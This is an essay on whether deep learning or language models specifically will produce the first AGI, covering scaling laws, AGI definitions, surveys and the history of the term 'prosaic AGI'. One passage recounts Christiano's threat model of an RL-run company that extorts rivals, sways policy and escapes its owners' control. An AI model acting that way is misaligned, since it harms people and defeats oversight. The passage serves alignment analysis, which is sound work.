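# Deep learning or language models: two claims about whether known methods lead to general AI

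## Neural networks, language models and the question of whether known methods suffice

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that does nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as skilled people do. Researchers have argued about how to build one for about as long as the field has existed. In recent years the argument has centered on whether existing methods are enough. These methods are large neural networks trained on very large bodies of data, especially the language models behind products such as ChatGPT. Some forecasters expect them to reach AGI with more computing power and steady refinement, while others think that someone must first discover something new. Both groups base their arguments on how these systems learn.

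### How a language model learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as setting negative numbers to zero. When a language model is given the unfinished sentence "She poured the coffee into the", a program splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into numbers. From these numbers, the network calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the network gives "cup" about the same probability as "Tuesday".

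Training changes the parameters. Suppose that the text goes on with "cup", and that the network gave "cup" a probability of 0.02. The loss, which measures the error, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 3.9. (At a probability of 0.5 it would be 0.7.) Gradient descent works out for every parameter whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, and then moves each parameter a little way downhill:

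$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L$$

Here θ stands for all the parameters, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the step size. Each step changes the parameters very little, so a training run repeats it many thousands of times on different text. The procedure is not specific to language, and engineers also use it to train networks that label photographs, predict video or steer a robot arm.

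Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. For a language model, it means gradient descent on next-token prediction over a very large collection of web pages, books and computer code. Nobody has to label the data, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text. The coffee sentence alone provides half a dozen such exercises. To do well on all of them, a network has to learn grammar, many facts and, in some form, the regularity that liquids go into containers, though it is disputed what that form is.

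Most large language models use the transformer, a network design from 2017. Its central component, attention, calculates at each position in the text how much weight to give each earlier position, then combines information from them in those proportions. After "She poured the coffee into the", a trained model can give a lot of weight to "poured" and "coffee" and little to "She". During training, a chip can do this for all positions in a text at once, which helped make training on trillions of tokens practical.

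Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system on the results of its actions in an environment. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as the rules by which a situation changes, partly in response to what the system does, together with a reward function that assigns a number to each change. For example, a model might write out a full procedure for making coffee and receive one point if the coffee is drinkable. The training algorithm then makes the choices that led to the point more likely. Because the score comes at the end and does not show which step went wrong, the system has to find good behaviour by trial and error. This is very slow for a system that starts from nothing, which is one reason developers of language models pretrain first and apply RL afterwards. RL does not depend on language, and DeepMind used it for AlphaGo, the program that beat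 the best human players at Go.

### What the scaling law predicts

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed that the loss of a language model falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. A fitted formula of this kind is a scaling law. The common form of it comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses with three terms:

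$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no predictor can get below, because text is partly unpredictable (the coffee might have gone into a mug or a flask). The second term is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to the results of training runs.

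The constants in the 2022 paper were somewhat wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. They traced the errors to an optimisation program that had stopped too early and to rounding in the printed values. Their version keeps the three terms, with E = 1.8172 for the floor, A = 482.01 and α = 0.3478 for the size term, and B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658 for the data term.

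DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same computing budget, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much text. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The corrected formula gives the following results for both models and for a hypothetical model ten times the size of Chinchilla, trained on ten times as much text as Chinchilla.

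| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Chinchilla × 10 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.886 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable error came from training on too little text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised that a tenfold increase in computing should go mainly into size, with 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by a little over threefold each. They attributed the earlier result to a training schedule that did not vary with the amount of data and to the small size of most of the 2020 models. The shape of the curve still matters for forecasting. The imaginary model needs a hundred times Chinchilla's computing and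 lowers the loss by about 0.09. The typical (geometric mean) probability it assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and at the loss floor that probability would be 16.2%.

I would not trust the third decimal place of these figures. The fitted runs went up to about 16 billion parameters, so even the Chinchilla figure is an extrapolation, and the last row also assumes 14 trillion tokens of text that the model has not seen before. The floor is uncertain too. Chinchilla is about 0.23 above it with the 2022 constants and about 0.16 above it with the corrected ones, a large difference for estimating how much improvement is left. *Skaling* (2026) compares the 2022 formula with a revised one on several collections of training runs. Where the comparison extends far beyond the fitted range, the older formula's errors are at least three times as large as inside it, and the revised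 formula does better in most comparisons. Such results are hard for outsiders to check. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that many groups release neither their models nor their code, and suggests that this may contribute to their contradictory conclusions.

The three-term form also applies to some models that do not predict text strictly from left to right. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits it to networks that generate text by refining a whole passage over several steps instead of adding one token at a time. Model size and data should again grow at about the same rate, though these models need 2.2 to 6.7 times more data for a given compute budget than the Chinchilla rule prescribes.

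The formula predicts loss, which is an average over all tokens. A model can lower it by placing commas better or by getting the last line of a proof right, and the formula does not distinguish between these improvements. Chinchilla's predicted loss was only slightly lower than Gopher's, but its average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher's. In college mathematics, however, Chinchilla scored 32% and Gopher 37%. The formula also has no term for RL, tool use or the time a model spends working on a problem, all of which affect what a finished system can do. Genewein and colleagues consider scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range, but they also point to cases where the simple laws break down. A forecaster can extrapolate a loss curve to conclude that the next model will predict text better, but not to determine at what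 loss a model could run a laboratory, or whether any loss would be low enough.

### What counts as AGI

Forecasts of AGI also differ because people define AGI differently. The charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, mean a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the well-educated adult as their standard. The definition used here is stricter than the last two because it compares the system with people skilled at the work in question, across nearly all cognitive work.

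Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest in making a definition of AGI measurable. They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, gave each a weight of 10%, and scored GPT-4 (2023) at 27% and GPT-5 (2025) at 57%. The scores are out of date, but their breakdown is still useful. GPT-5 got 29 of a possible 30 points for general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but neither model got any points for storing new long-term memories. A definition that left memory out, or gave it a weight of 2%, would have put GPT-5 noticeably closer to AGI.

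Physical skill makes an even bigger difference. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors", and Genewein and colleagues leave progress in robotics outside their scope. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) objects that a definition confined to "cognitive tasks" seems to leave out abilities such as locomotion and so can't claim to be general. Its co-authors include Yann LeCun, a Turing Award laureate and prominent critic of language models. The paper cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers while the things people find easiest, such as walking, are hard. It also cites a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee, something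 a language model can't do just by completing sentences.

I use AGI in a sense that does not require a body, so the coffee test does not count, and a system that works entirely through a keyboard and a screen can qualify. If the test did count, anyone who expects language models to become AGI would have to explain where the dexterity will come from, and the forecast would depend on progress in robot hardware. AGI in this sense still requires reasoning about physical things. Judging whether a stack of plates will topple, or planning the order of work in a kitchen, is cognitive work that skilled people do, and the tests of Hendrycks and colleagues likewise include spatial reasoning and navigation. Leaving out physical skill therefore does not answer the critics' case, much of which concerns understanding of the physical world.

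The wording of a forecasting question can move the predicted date of general AI by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69-year gap is strange, because a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues attribute it partly to the question's framing and partly to deployment, which they take full automation to require as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, both the definitions and the dates are closer together. At one reading, the median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one. Those medians shift often, and the criteria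 behind them are less demanding than many common definitions of AGI.

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the term. They argue that humans are specialists, shaped by evolution for a narrow range of tasks, and that a better goal is a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do. They may well be right about the word "general", but a forecaster still needs a criterion that somebody can check, and "anything important" is no easier to check than "most economically valuable work". Their emphasis on learning is more useful, because it distinguishes being able to do a job already from being able to learn it in a week, though skilled people usually have both abilities.

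### Whether known methods can cover the distance

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI still disagree about how it will be reached. Sarma and colleagues call this the capability crux and consider it arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. The question is whether existing deep learning architectures, which use many-layered neural networks, will reach AGI with more computing and data, or whether AGI needs fundamentally new approaches. They split it into whether the present trend will continue and whether that trend leads to general intelligence. Scaling laws are evidence on the first point but offer very little on the second, so forecasters have to argue from what current systems can do, which by 2026 includes writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, and what they cannot do.

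The phrase "existing deep learning" is still ambiguous, because it can cover more than language models. Goldfeder and colleagues recommend self-supervised learning, in which the training answers come from the data itself, as in pretraining, and world models, which are learned components that predict how a situation will change, including in response to the system's own actions. Both can use neural networks trained by gradient descent, and neither requires a language model. A person can therefore think that known methods are enough and also that language models are a dead end. Sarma and colleagues put LeCun in the same broad camp as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, although the two disagree about whether deep learning itself can lead to AGI, which Marcus doubts. A forecaster who expects AGI without new ideas thus has to consider whether extending known methods can be enough and, if so,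 which of those methods will lead to AGI.

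## The broad claim and the narrow claim, stated exactly

The broad claim is that neural networks trained by gradient descent, in some arrangement, will be the core of the first AGI. The narrow claim is that scaled language models, with further training and ordinary add-ons, will be the core of the first AGI. Here, a network counts as a language model if it was first trained to predict the next token in text, often with images, sound or code as further input. Both claims, and all the probabilities below, are conditional on somebody eventually building an AGI.

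"Core" needs a definition too, because any AGI will also run on plenty of ordinary software. A rough test is to replace a component with a simple conventional substitute and see how much of the system's ability remains. A coding assistant's language model is its core by this test, because the assistant can still write code without its calculator but not without the model. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 Scientific American article, cites the chess program Stockfish as a neural network paired with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. The network is hardly Stockfish's core, since the program could already beat the best human players before its developers added the network in 2020. The test can't identify a single core when a system depends equally on two components, which is a difficulty for hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs.

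### How the two claims are related

Since language models are themselves neural networks trained by gradient descent, the broad claim must be true if the narrow one is, so the narrow claim cannot be the more probable of the two:

$$P(\text{narrow}) = P(\text{broad}) \times P(\text{narrow} \mid \text{broad}) \le P(\text{broad})$$

(This link would not hold for a next-token predictor trained by some other method, but the narrow claim is about the kind of language models developers now scale.) Three possibilities remain. The probabilities in the table only illustrate the arithmetic.

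| Possibility | Core of the first AGI | Example | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | A language model | A descendant of today's chatbots with a better memory | 50% |
| Broad true, narrow false | Another network trained by gradient descent | A system that learned mainly from video and its own actions | 35% |
| Both false | Something else | A program search that uses networks only for hints | 15% |

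On these numbers, the broad claim has a probability of 85% and the narrow claim 50%. Someone who became certain of the broad claim should then give the narrow one 50/85, or about 59%. A forecaster who gave language models 70% and deep learning in general 60% would be contradicting herself. This mistake is easy to make because "some neural network" sounds vague, while the forecast about language models comes with products, companies and a track record, which make it more persuasive but not more likely.

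The claims conflict only as forecasts of how the first AGI will be built. A forecaster who expects a language model and one who expects a network trained on video both accept the broad claim, but they disagree about which row of the table will come true. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes LeCun as thinking that the first AGIs may come from deep learning but not from language models, which puts him in the middle row. It describes Marcus as expecting a combination of deep learning with something else. That could put him in the middle row or the bottom one, depending on which part contributes more.

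An argument against language models also lowers the probability of the broad claim, but by less. Suppose researchers discover a failure in language models that is three times as likely in each of the two lower rows, where the narrow claim is false, as in the top row. The weights of 50, 35 and 15 become 50, 105 and 45, and dividing by their total gives 25%, 52.5% and 22.5%. The narrow claim falls from 50% to 25%, while the broad claim falls only from 85% to 77.5%. A failure of gradient descent itself, if it were three times as likely in the bottom row as in the other two, would instead lower the broad claim to about 65% and the narrow claim to about 38%. Critics of language models therefore need to say which kind of failure they have found.

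### Three strengths of the narrow claim

In its strongest form, the narrow claim is that pretraining alone will produce AGI once the model and its data are large enough. No leading developer still relies on pretraining alone. Genewein and colleagues describe the current method as pretraining followed by several stages of further training, after which the parameters no longer change. In use, the model also gets extra time to reason, retrieved documents and tools. Critics often argue against the strongest form anyway. Fortune (2025) quotes LeCun as denying that "just scaling up LLMs" (large language models) will lead to human-level AI. Many people who expect language models to reach AGI could agree with him, because the word "just" limits his denial to scaling alone.

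Without further qualification, "the narrow claim" means the middle form, which adds RL, tools and memory to pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that the later training stages, often built on synthetic RL tasks, have begun to match and exceed pretraining in the amount of compute they use. A model trained mostly by trial and error can therefore still count as a language model, because the definition depends only on the first stage of training. If such a system became the first AGI, the narrow claim would be true, but it would be hard to tell how much predicting text had contributed.

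The weakest form makes the language model one part among several. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for systems of cooperating agents and against scaling a single model. Their reasoning starts from tasks that pull one set of parameters in different directions. A single model minimises its average loss over all the tasks, and if no one setting of the parameters is best for every task, the model must compromise. A system that sends each task to a specialist avoids the compromise. They then compare how the errors of the two designs shrink as the number of training examples, N, grows. Leaving out constant factors, the ratio of the specialists' error to the single model's is about

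$$K \cdot N^{\frac{1}{D} - \frac{1}{d}}$$

K is the number of task types, D is the number of dimensions in the full input, and d is the number needed for the most complex single task. With K = 10, D = 20 and d = 5, the ratio is about 1.3 at a million examples and 0.45 at a billion, so the specialists do worse at first and better once there is enough data.

This result depends on the favourable assumptions that the routing makes almost no errors and that the single model has to learn across all D dimensions as if it could not discover any structure in the tasks. A large network may well discover much of that structure. Many current models also route internally, using a mixture-of-experts design that passes each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Even if Liao and colleagues are right, their conclusion does little to weaken the narrow claim, because two of their early examples of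 such systems, the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, run on language models. The narrow claim would be true if a team of language models together reached AGI, but false if the language model only translated a user's requests for some other network that did the planning.

### Being able to reach AGI and reaching it first

Both claims are about the first AGI, which is a stricter standard than whether a method could eventually produce one. Suppose that language models would reach AGI in 2045, but a system trained mainly on video reaches it in 2038. The narrow claim is then false, even though language models would have worked later. The table's middle row therefore includes both a future in which language models cannot reach AGI and one in which they could, but something else gets there first. A critic who calls language models a dead end is predicting the first of these futures.

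To be useful, the claim that language models "could" reach AGI also has to mean that they could do so with the computing, data and time that people might plausibly gather. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that transformers are universal approximators, which roughly means that a large enough one can imitate almost any well-behaved mapping from one sequence to another. Some setting of the parameters would then presumably reproduce what a skilled person types at a keyboard. But the proof does not show that gradient descent would find that setting, or how much data the search would need.

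*New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes a similar argument for the broad claim: the human brain is a neural network and has general intelligence, so AGI will very likely use neural networks. This is decent evidence that some neural network can be general, but weaker evidence about gradient descent, since the essay concedes that deep learning is not exactly analogous to the brain. The brain argument also doesn't show which system will come first. The essay separately argues that the leading laboratories will not risk switching to something new as long as language models keep improving with more computing. This incentive makes language models more likely to come first even if a better method exists, though a smaller group with less invested in them might still take the risk.

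### What counts as a new idea

Neither claim quite means that AGI needs no fundamentally new ideas, or, in Paul Christiano's term, that it will be "prosaic", though people often describe the belief behind both claims this way. The transformer was a new idea in 2017, but engineers train it by gradient descent like the networks before it, and the next important idea could fit the broad claim in the same way. A critic who expects the first AGI to be a neural network of a design nobody has invented yet can accept the broad claim and still deny that existing methods suffice.

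*New Paradigms Won't Save You* treats the question as a matter of degree rather than yes or no. It draws the field's history as a family tree, with neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, transformers and language models in 2017, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. It then asks which common ancestor AGI and today's language models will share. Under the narrow claim, their branches separate after 2017, if they separate at all. The broad claim allows them to separate much earlier. One fault in the tree is that it puts transformers and language models at the same point, although a transformer trained only on video is not a language model and a next-token predictor can be a language model without being a transformer.

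Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm, which a very large research community already works on with frontier-scale models, from paradigm shifts. Their examples of evolutions include much longer context, working memory, continual learning (lasting learning from new experience after release) and training agents to act in interactive environments. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, and are much harder to predict. The paper reports a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is insufficient for human-level AGI, and Genewein and colleagues expect that some of the evolutions will be necessary. The narrow claim allows for additions, so the consensus contradicts only the strongest form of the claim and the middle form as it stands today.

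This distinction can help define "ordinary add-ons". An add-on is ordinary if it leaves the pretrained language model in place and many researchers already work on it at frontier scale. Without some such limit, whatever the laboratories invented next could count as an ordinary add-on, and the narrow claim could never be wrong.

The line between a shift and an evolution is blurry, though. It depends on how many people are working on an idea, so a shift can become an evolution simply because more researchers take it up. Genewein and colleagues name explicit representations of world models as a possible paradigm shift, but they also include robust internal world models among the evolutions, whether engineers build them in or they emerge by themselves. The evolutions also include architectures such as Mamba, which would replace the transformer's attention with something that needs less computation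 on long inputs, although a new architecture might seem to be a clear shift.

A paradigm shift need not refute the broad claim either. RL-based pretraining, another of the paper's examples, would replace the stage that makes something a language model, so a first AGI built that way would refute the narrow claim. If its makers still used gradient descent, the broad claim would hold. A new optimisation procedure that replaced gradient descent would refute both. So "AGI requires a paradigm shift" is compatible with the middle and bottom rows of the table, and a forecaster who predicts a shift should say which part of the present method she expects it to replace.

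### Four hard cases

A transformer that takes in text, images and sound is a language model under the definition if developers pretrained it to predict text tokens, with the images and sound as additional input, even if it also interprets images well. A model that was trained mostly on video and learned language from a small set of captions is not a language model. The definition does not give a clear answer for a model trained from the start on equal parts of text and video, so forecasters betting on the narrow claim should agree in advance on how much of pretraining has to be text.

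A robot policy, the program that turns what a robot senses into movements, can also start from a language model. Engineers can train a pretrained model further until it outputs motor commands instead of words. If that network does the understanding and deciding, the language model is still the core. In another design, the language model only turns "make some coffee" into a list of steps, and a separately trained controller handles everything that happens in the kitchen. AGI does not require a body, so either claim could come true without these robots. But if the first AGI used the second design and its general ability came from the controller, only the broad claim would be true.

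Suppose an agent learns games from scratch by reinforcement learning, using a neural network and gradient descent but no language model. If a scaled-up descendant became the first AGI, the broad claim would be true and the narrow one false. This is slightly less clear if the agent also uses search, as such agents often do. DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to pick promising moves and search to look ahead through them. Scientific American counts it as a neurosymbolic system, while others consider it a triumph of deep learning. Whether a descendant of such a system supported the broad claim would depend on how much of its general ability came from the networks.

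Suppose, as a last case, that a language model short of AGI but very good at AI research invents a new kind of network, and that this network becomes the first AGI. The narrow claim is then false, because it is about what the first AGI is made of, not who or what designed it. The broad claim is true if the new network learns by gradient descent. People who expected language models to lead to AGI would feel vindicated, with some reason, and the narrow claim could fail in this way without delaying AGI.

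### What the AAAI survey asked

A 2025 survey shows how easily the two claims can be confused. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) set up a panel of 24 researchers to assess the state of the field, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The panel also surveyed the wider community, and 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). That wording doesn't mention language models, and the panel took the result as a sign of doubt about current machine learning paradigms in general.

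Retellings of the result do mention language models. Fortune presented it as support for LeCun's remark about them. The Decoder put them in its headline, and RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reported that a significant majority doubted "the current technology of large language models". This inference is partly fair, because anyone who expects scaling up to fail for every current approach must expect it to fail for language models too. But a respondent could choose "unlikely" and still expect a language model with a better memory to become AGI, because improving its memory is not scaling up. LeCun and Marcus could also give the same answer for different reasons. The 76% is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the narrow claim, but it is little evidence for or against the middle form or the broad claim.

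The panel asked another question that comes closer to the broad claim. RTInsights reports that 84% believed neural networks alone are insufficient for AGI. Someone could agree with that and still hold the broad claim, which permits other parts as long as networks are the core. A further question asked for the minimum share of symbolic techniques that human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said half or more, and 24.8% said three quarters or more. These answers are harder to reconcile with the broad claim, but it is unclear whether a percentage of symbolic techniques would measure lines of code, computing time or importance, and respondents may have interpreted it differently.

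The sample is also a reason for some caution. Of the survey's 475 respondents, about 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. Respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, but only 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people. If only 31% answered the AGI questions, it would represent about 112 respondents, all of whom had chosen to answer on that topic.

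The answers are also more than a year and a half old, and expert opinion on AGI can change quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that the 2047 median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 13 years earlier than the median in a similar 2022 survey. Some respondents who answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey may have since changed their minds, in either direction.

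## How "prosaic AGI" came to mean language models

Many people who reported on the AAAI survey took its question about "current AI approaches" to be about language models. People have also come to use the term "prosaic AGI" to mean language models. Paul Christiano introduced the term in November 2016, six years before ChatGPT, while working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The systems he described were more like a program that plays games or runs a company than a chatbot.

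### The 2016 definition

Christiano defined prosaic AGI as an AGI that can replicate human behaviour but involves no qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works. Its builders would still learn a lot, such as which approach works and how to design and train very large models, but they would not come across any "unknown unknowns", discoveries that nobody in 2016 knew to look for. The ingredients he had in mind were not specific to text: a large neural network that reproduces fast, intuitive human thinking, simple mechanisms such as memory and attention attached to it, and some variant of RL to train the combination, possibly with help from imitating people.

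The word "prosaic" marked a contrast with AGI built on a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, thought a safe AGI would most likely require that understanding, perhaps in the form of a theory resembling Bayesian probability. They doubted that anyone could align a messy AGI that gradient descent had found and nobody understood. There was little reason in that debate to distinguish language models, video models and game-playing agents, since all of them were trained by gradient descent.

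Christiano put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10%. He saw no convincing argument against it, and over the previous 30 years learning algorithms with lots of computing and data had done surprisingly well compared with methods that depend on understanding how to think. He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way that AGI might work could easily have given 10–20% to the same group of methods. He argued that his estimate was high enough for alignment researchers to make prosaic AGI their largest focus, because even a one-in-ten chance of an AGI that nobody knows how to align is a big problem. If prosaic AGI was possible at all, he thought there was a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, or by 2026 to 2036.

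He also argued that researchers could start before they knew which design would prove right. If the most likely design has probability p, knowing the right one in advance speeds up the work by a factor of at most 1/p. For example, if p is 25%, a researcher who works on that design has a one in four chance of doing useful work, so knowing the right design could make her at most four times as productive. By the same reasoning, it makes sense to concentrate on a single design once it becomes much more likely than the rest. Many alignment researchers later did roughly this with language models, which didn't require them to change what "prosaic" meant.

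### Why the early examples were agents

Christiano expected that developers would most likely train a superhuman prosaic AGI by RL, because other frameworks would need new ideas to get beyond human performance. A system that learns by copying people sees no examples of anything better than people, whereas RL can reward a system for getting a higher game score or making more profit than any person has. AlphaGo had won its match eight months earlier, and Christiano found it easy to imagine a prosaic RL system that learned to play games with superhuman competence and flexibility. Language was a weaker candidate. In 2026, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he recalled that AI couldn't string together a sentence a decade earlier. This is slightly exaggerated, since translation programs could, but no system of the time could hold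 a long conversation on any subject.

Christiano's example of the danger was a decentralised autonomous organisation, in effect a company that an RL system runs to maximise profit. It might make and sell cheaper widgets than its human competitors, but it might also influence government policy or extort its rivals if that were profitable. The shareholders could collect the gains only while they controlled the computing hardware and the reward signal, and such companies might in time become more powerful than their owners or the police. Christiano argued that RL lets developers optimise a number that is easy to calculate but gives them no ready way to make a system carry out human wishes.

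But he did not tie his research to one kind of system. The slides for *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) start from a "benchmark AI" made of whatever ingredients work. The task is to build an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and remains so as the ingredients improve. He notes that each possible AI poses a different problem. In an essay from about the same time, he took on the case of model-free RL, in which a system learns from its rewards without first learning to predict its surroundings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) likewise addresses how to create agents that behave as the user intends. It proposes learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training the agent on that function.

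By 2020 the range of candidates was wider. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whose work MIRI supported, compared a series of proposals for building safe advanced AI. The first was an RL agent whose developers would use transparency tools to look inside the network. Several others would train a system to imitate people or to win a human overseer's approval. Another, microscope AI, would not act, and people would study the trained network to find out what it had learned. The comparison therefore only partly fits the view that everybody assumed an agent. The threat model that Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, described in 2021 fits it better, because it was a model-based RL agent, which learns to predict its surroundings and uses the predictions to plan.

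### How the usual example changed

OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple code when given a few examples in its prompt, although it had been trained only to predict text. It was often wrong, but a single network of known design now attempted many kinds of cognitive work, which no game-playing agent did. In forum discussions, some people began to describe prosaic AGI as a much larger GPT with RL added. Nobody seems to have proposed a new definition, but someone who first saw the term in those discussions could easily have thought that this example was the definition.

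Christiano's career went in the same direction. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and eventually ran its language model alignment team (Filan 2021). While there, he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare a system's outputs, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and reinforcement learning trains the system to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. The method can also train simulated robots, but it became famous through chatbots. BetaKit reports that Geoffrey Hinton credits RLHF with enabling the public release of today's chatbots.

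The chatbots of 2022 already combined language modelling with RL, but RL played a fairly small part. It mostly changed how a model used what it had learned in pretraining, making it more likely to follow an instruction and less likely to ramble. Such a chatbot bore little resemblance to Christiano's profit-maximising company.

### How large-scale RL joined the two pictures

The resemblance grew from 2024. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows a chart that OpenAI published in September 2024 for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rises with the computing used in training and with the computing used in answering. Much of this newer RL uses tasks whose answers a program can check. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the industry analysts Kourabi and Patel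 (2026), reports that major gains in capability were coming from more RL computing by January 2026. Kourabi and Patel presented this as confirmation of their own earlier thesis, which is a reason for some caution, but Genewein and colleagues describe the same shift in computing towards the later stages of training.

RL and language modelling fit together easily because a language model already has the form of an agent. Kasy (2027), in *Foundations of machine learning*, a set of Oxford lecture slides, treats it as a policy, the rule by which an RL system chooses its actions. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of the single choices:

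$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here π is the policy, θ is again the parameters, T is the length of the response in tokens, y_t is the token at position t, and y_<t is the part of the response before it. Pretraining and RL both adjust the same parameters of the same function. Pretraining makes a human writer's tokens more likely, while RL makes the model's own tokens more likely when their score is above a baseline and less likely when it is below.

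The balance between them can still vary a great deal. Kasy's example is Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers train it on 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and another 150 billion in two further stages with the same objective, then use demonstrations, preferences and RL. A command to a computer is also a string of tokens, so a model trained this way can run programs, send messages and place orders, and an autonomous company would not need a different kind of network.

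The result looks quite like Christiano's 2016 sketch, in which a large network replicates human behaviour and RL takes it beyond the human level. He allowed for imitation but did not single out text as the thing to imitate, or suggest that predicting it would supply most of a system's general knowledge. A forecaster using the 2016 definition could have been right about prosaic AGI and still expected the wrong laboratory to lead.

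Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sees less of a change. In the interview *Dario Amodei*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that RL has no publicly known scaling law and asked what the scaling hypothesis now was. Amodei replied that he still held the hypothesis he had in 2017, when he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". OpenAI released the first GPT a year later, so the hypothesis can hardly have been about GPTs alone.

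### What the word covers now

People now use "prosaic AGI" in two senses, and neither is the same as the broad claim. The table applies both senses to five possible cores of the first AGI.

| Core of the first AGI | Prosaic in the 2016 sense? | Prosaic in the narrowed sense? | Broad claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A much larger language model with more RL | Yes | Yes | True |
| An RL agent built by known methods, without language pretraining | Yes | No | True |
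| A language model that works only because of a new idea about intelligence | No | Disputed | True |
| Another gradient-trained network that needs such an idea | No | No | True |
| A program designed from a theory of reasoning, with no trained network at its core | No | No | False |

Most of the current argument is about the case where language models need something more to reach AGI. One view in forum debates, based on the models of late 2025, is that pretraining will not produce AGI even with the computing available in 2026. On this view, RL can already give a model superhuman skill, but only in the narrow areas where developers apply it by hand, such as competition mathematics. A general form of RL that worked without this effort might be enough. The result would be prosaic in the 2016 sense if that general form came from steady engineering on a problem researchers already recognise, but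 not if it came from a discovery about the nature of learning. In the narrowed sense, the result would be prosaic either way, as long as the system was still recognisably a GPT. This makes the narrowed sense easier to apply, but it loses the distinction that Christiano introduced the term to make.

### Christiano in 2026

In November 2026 Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the three Hinton Lectures and a long interview. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning systems much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development does not slow down. His forecast is about the current trajectory, which consists largely of language models trained with more and more reinforcement learning.

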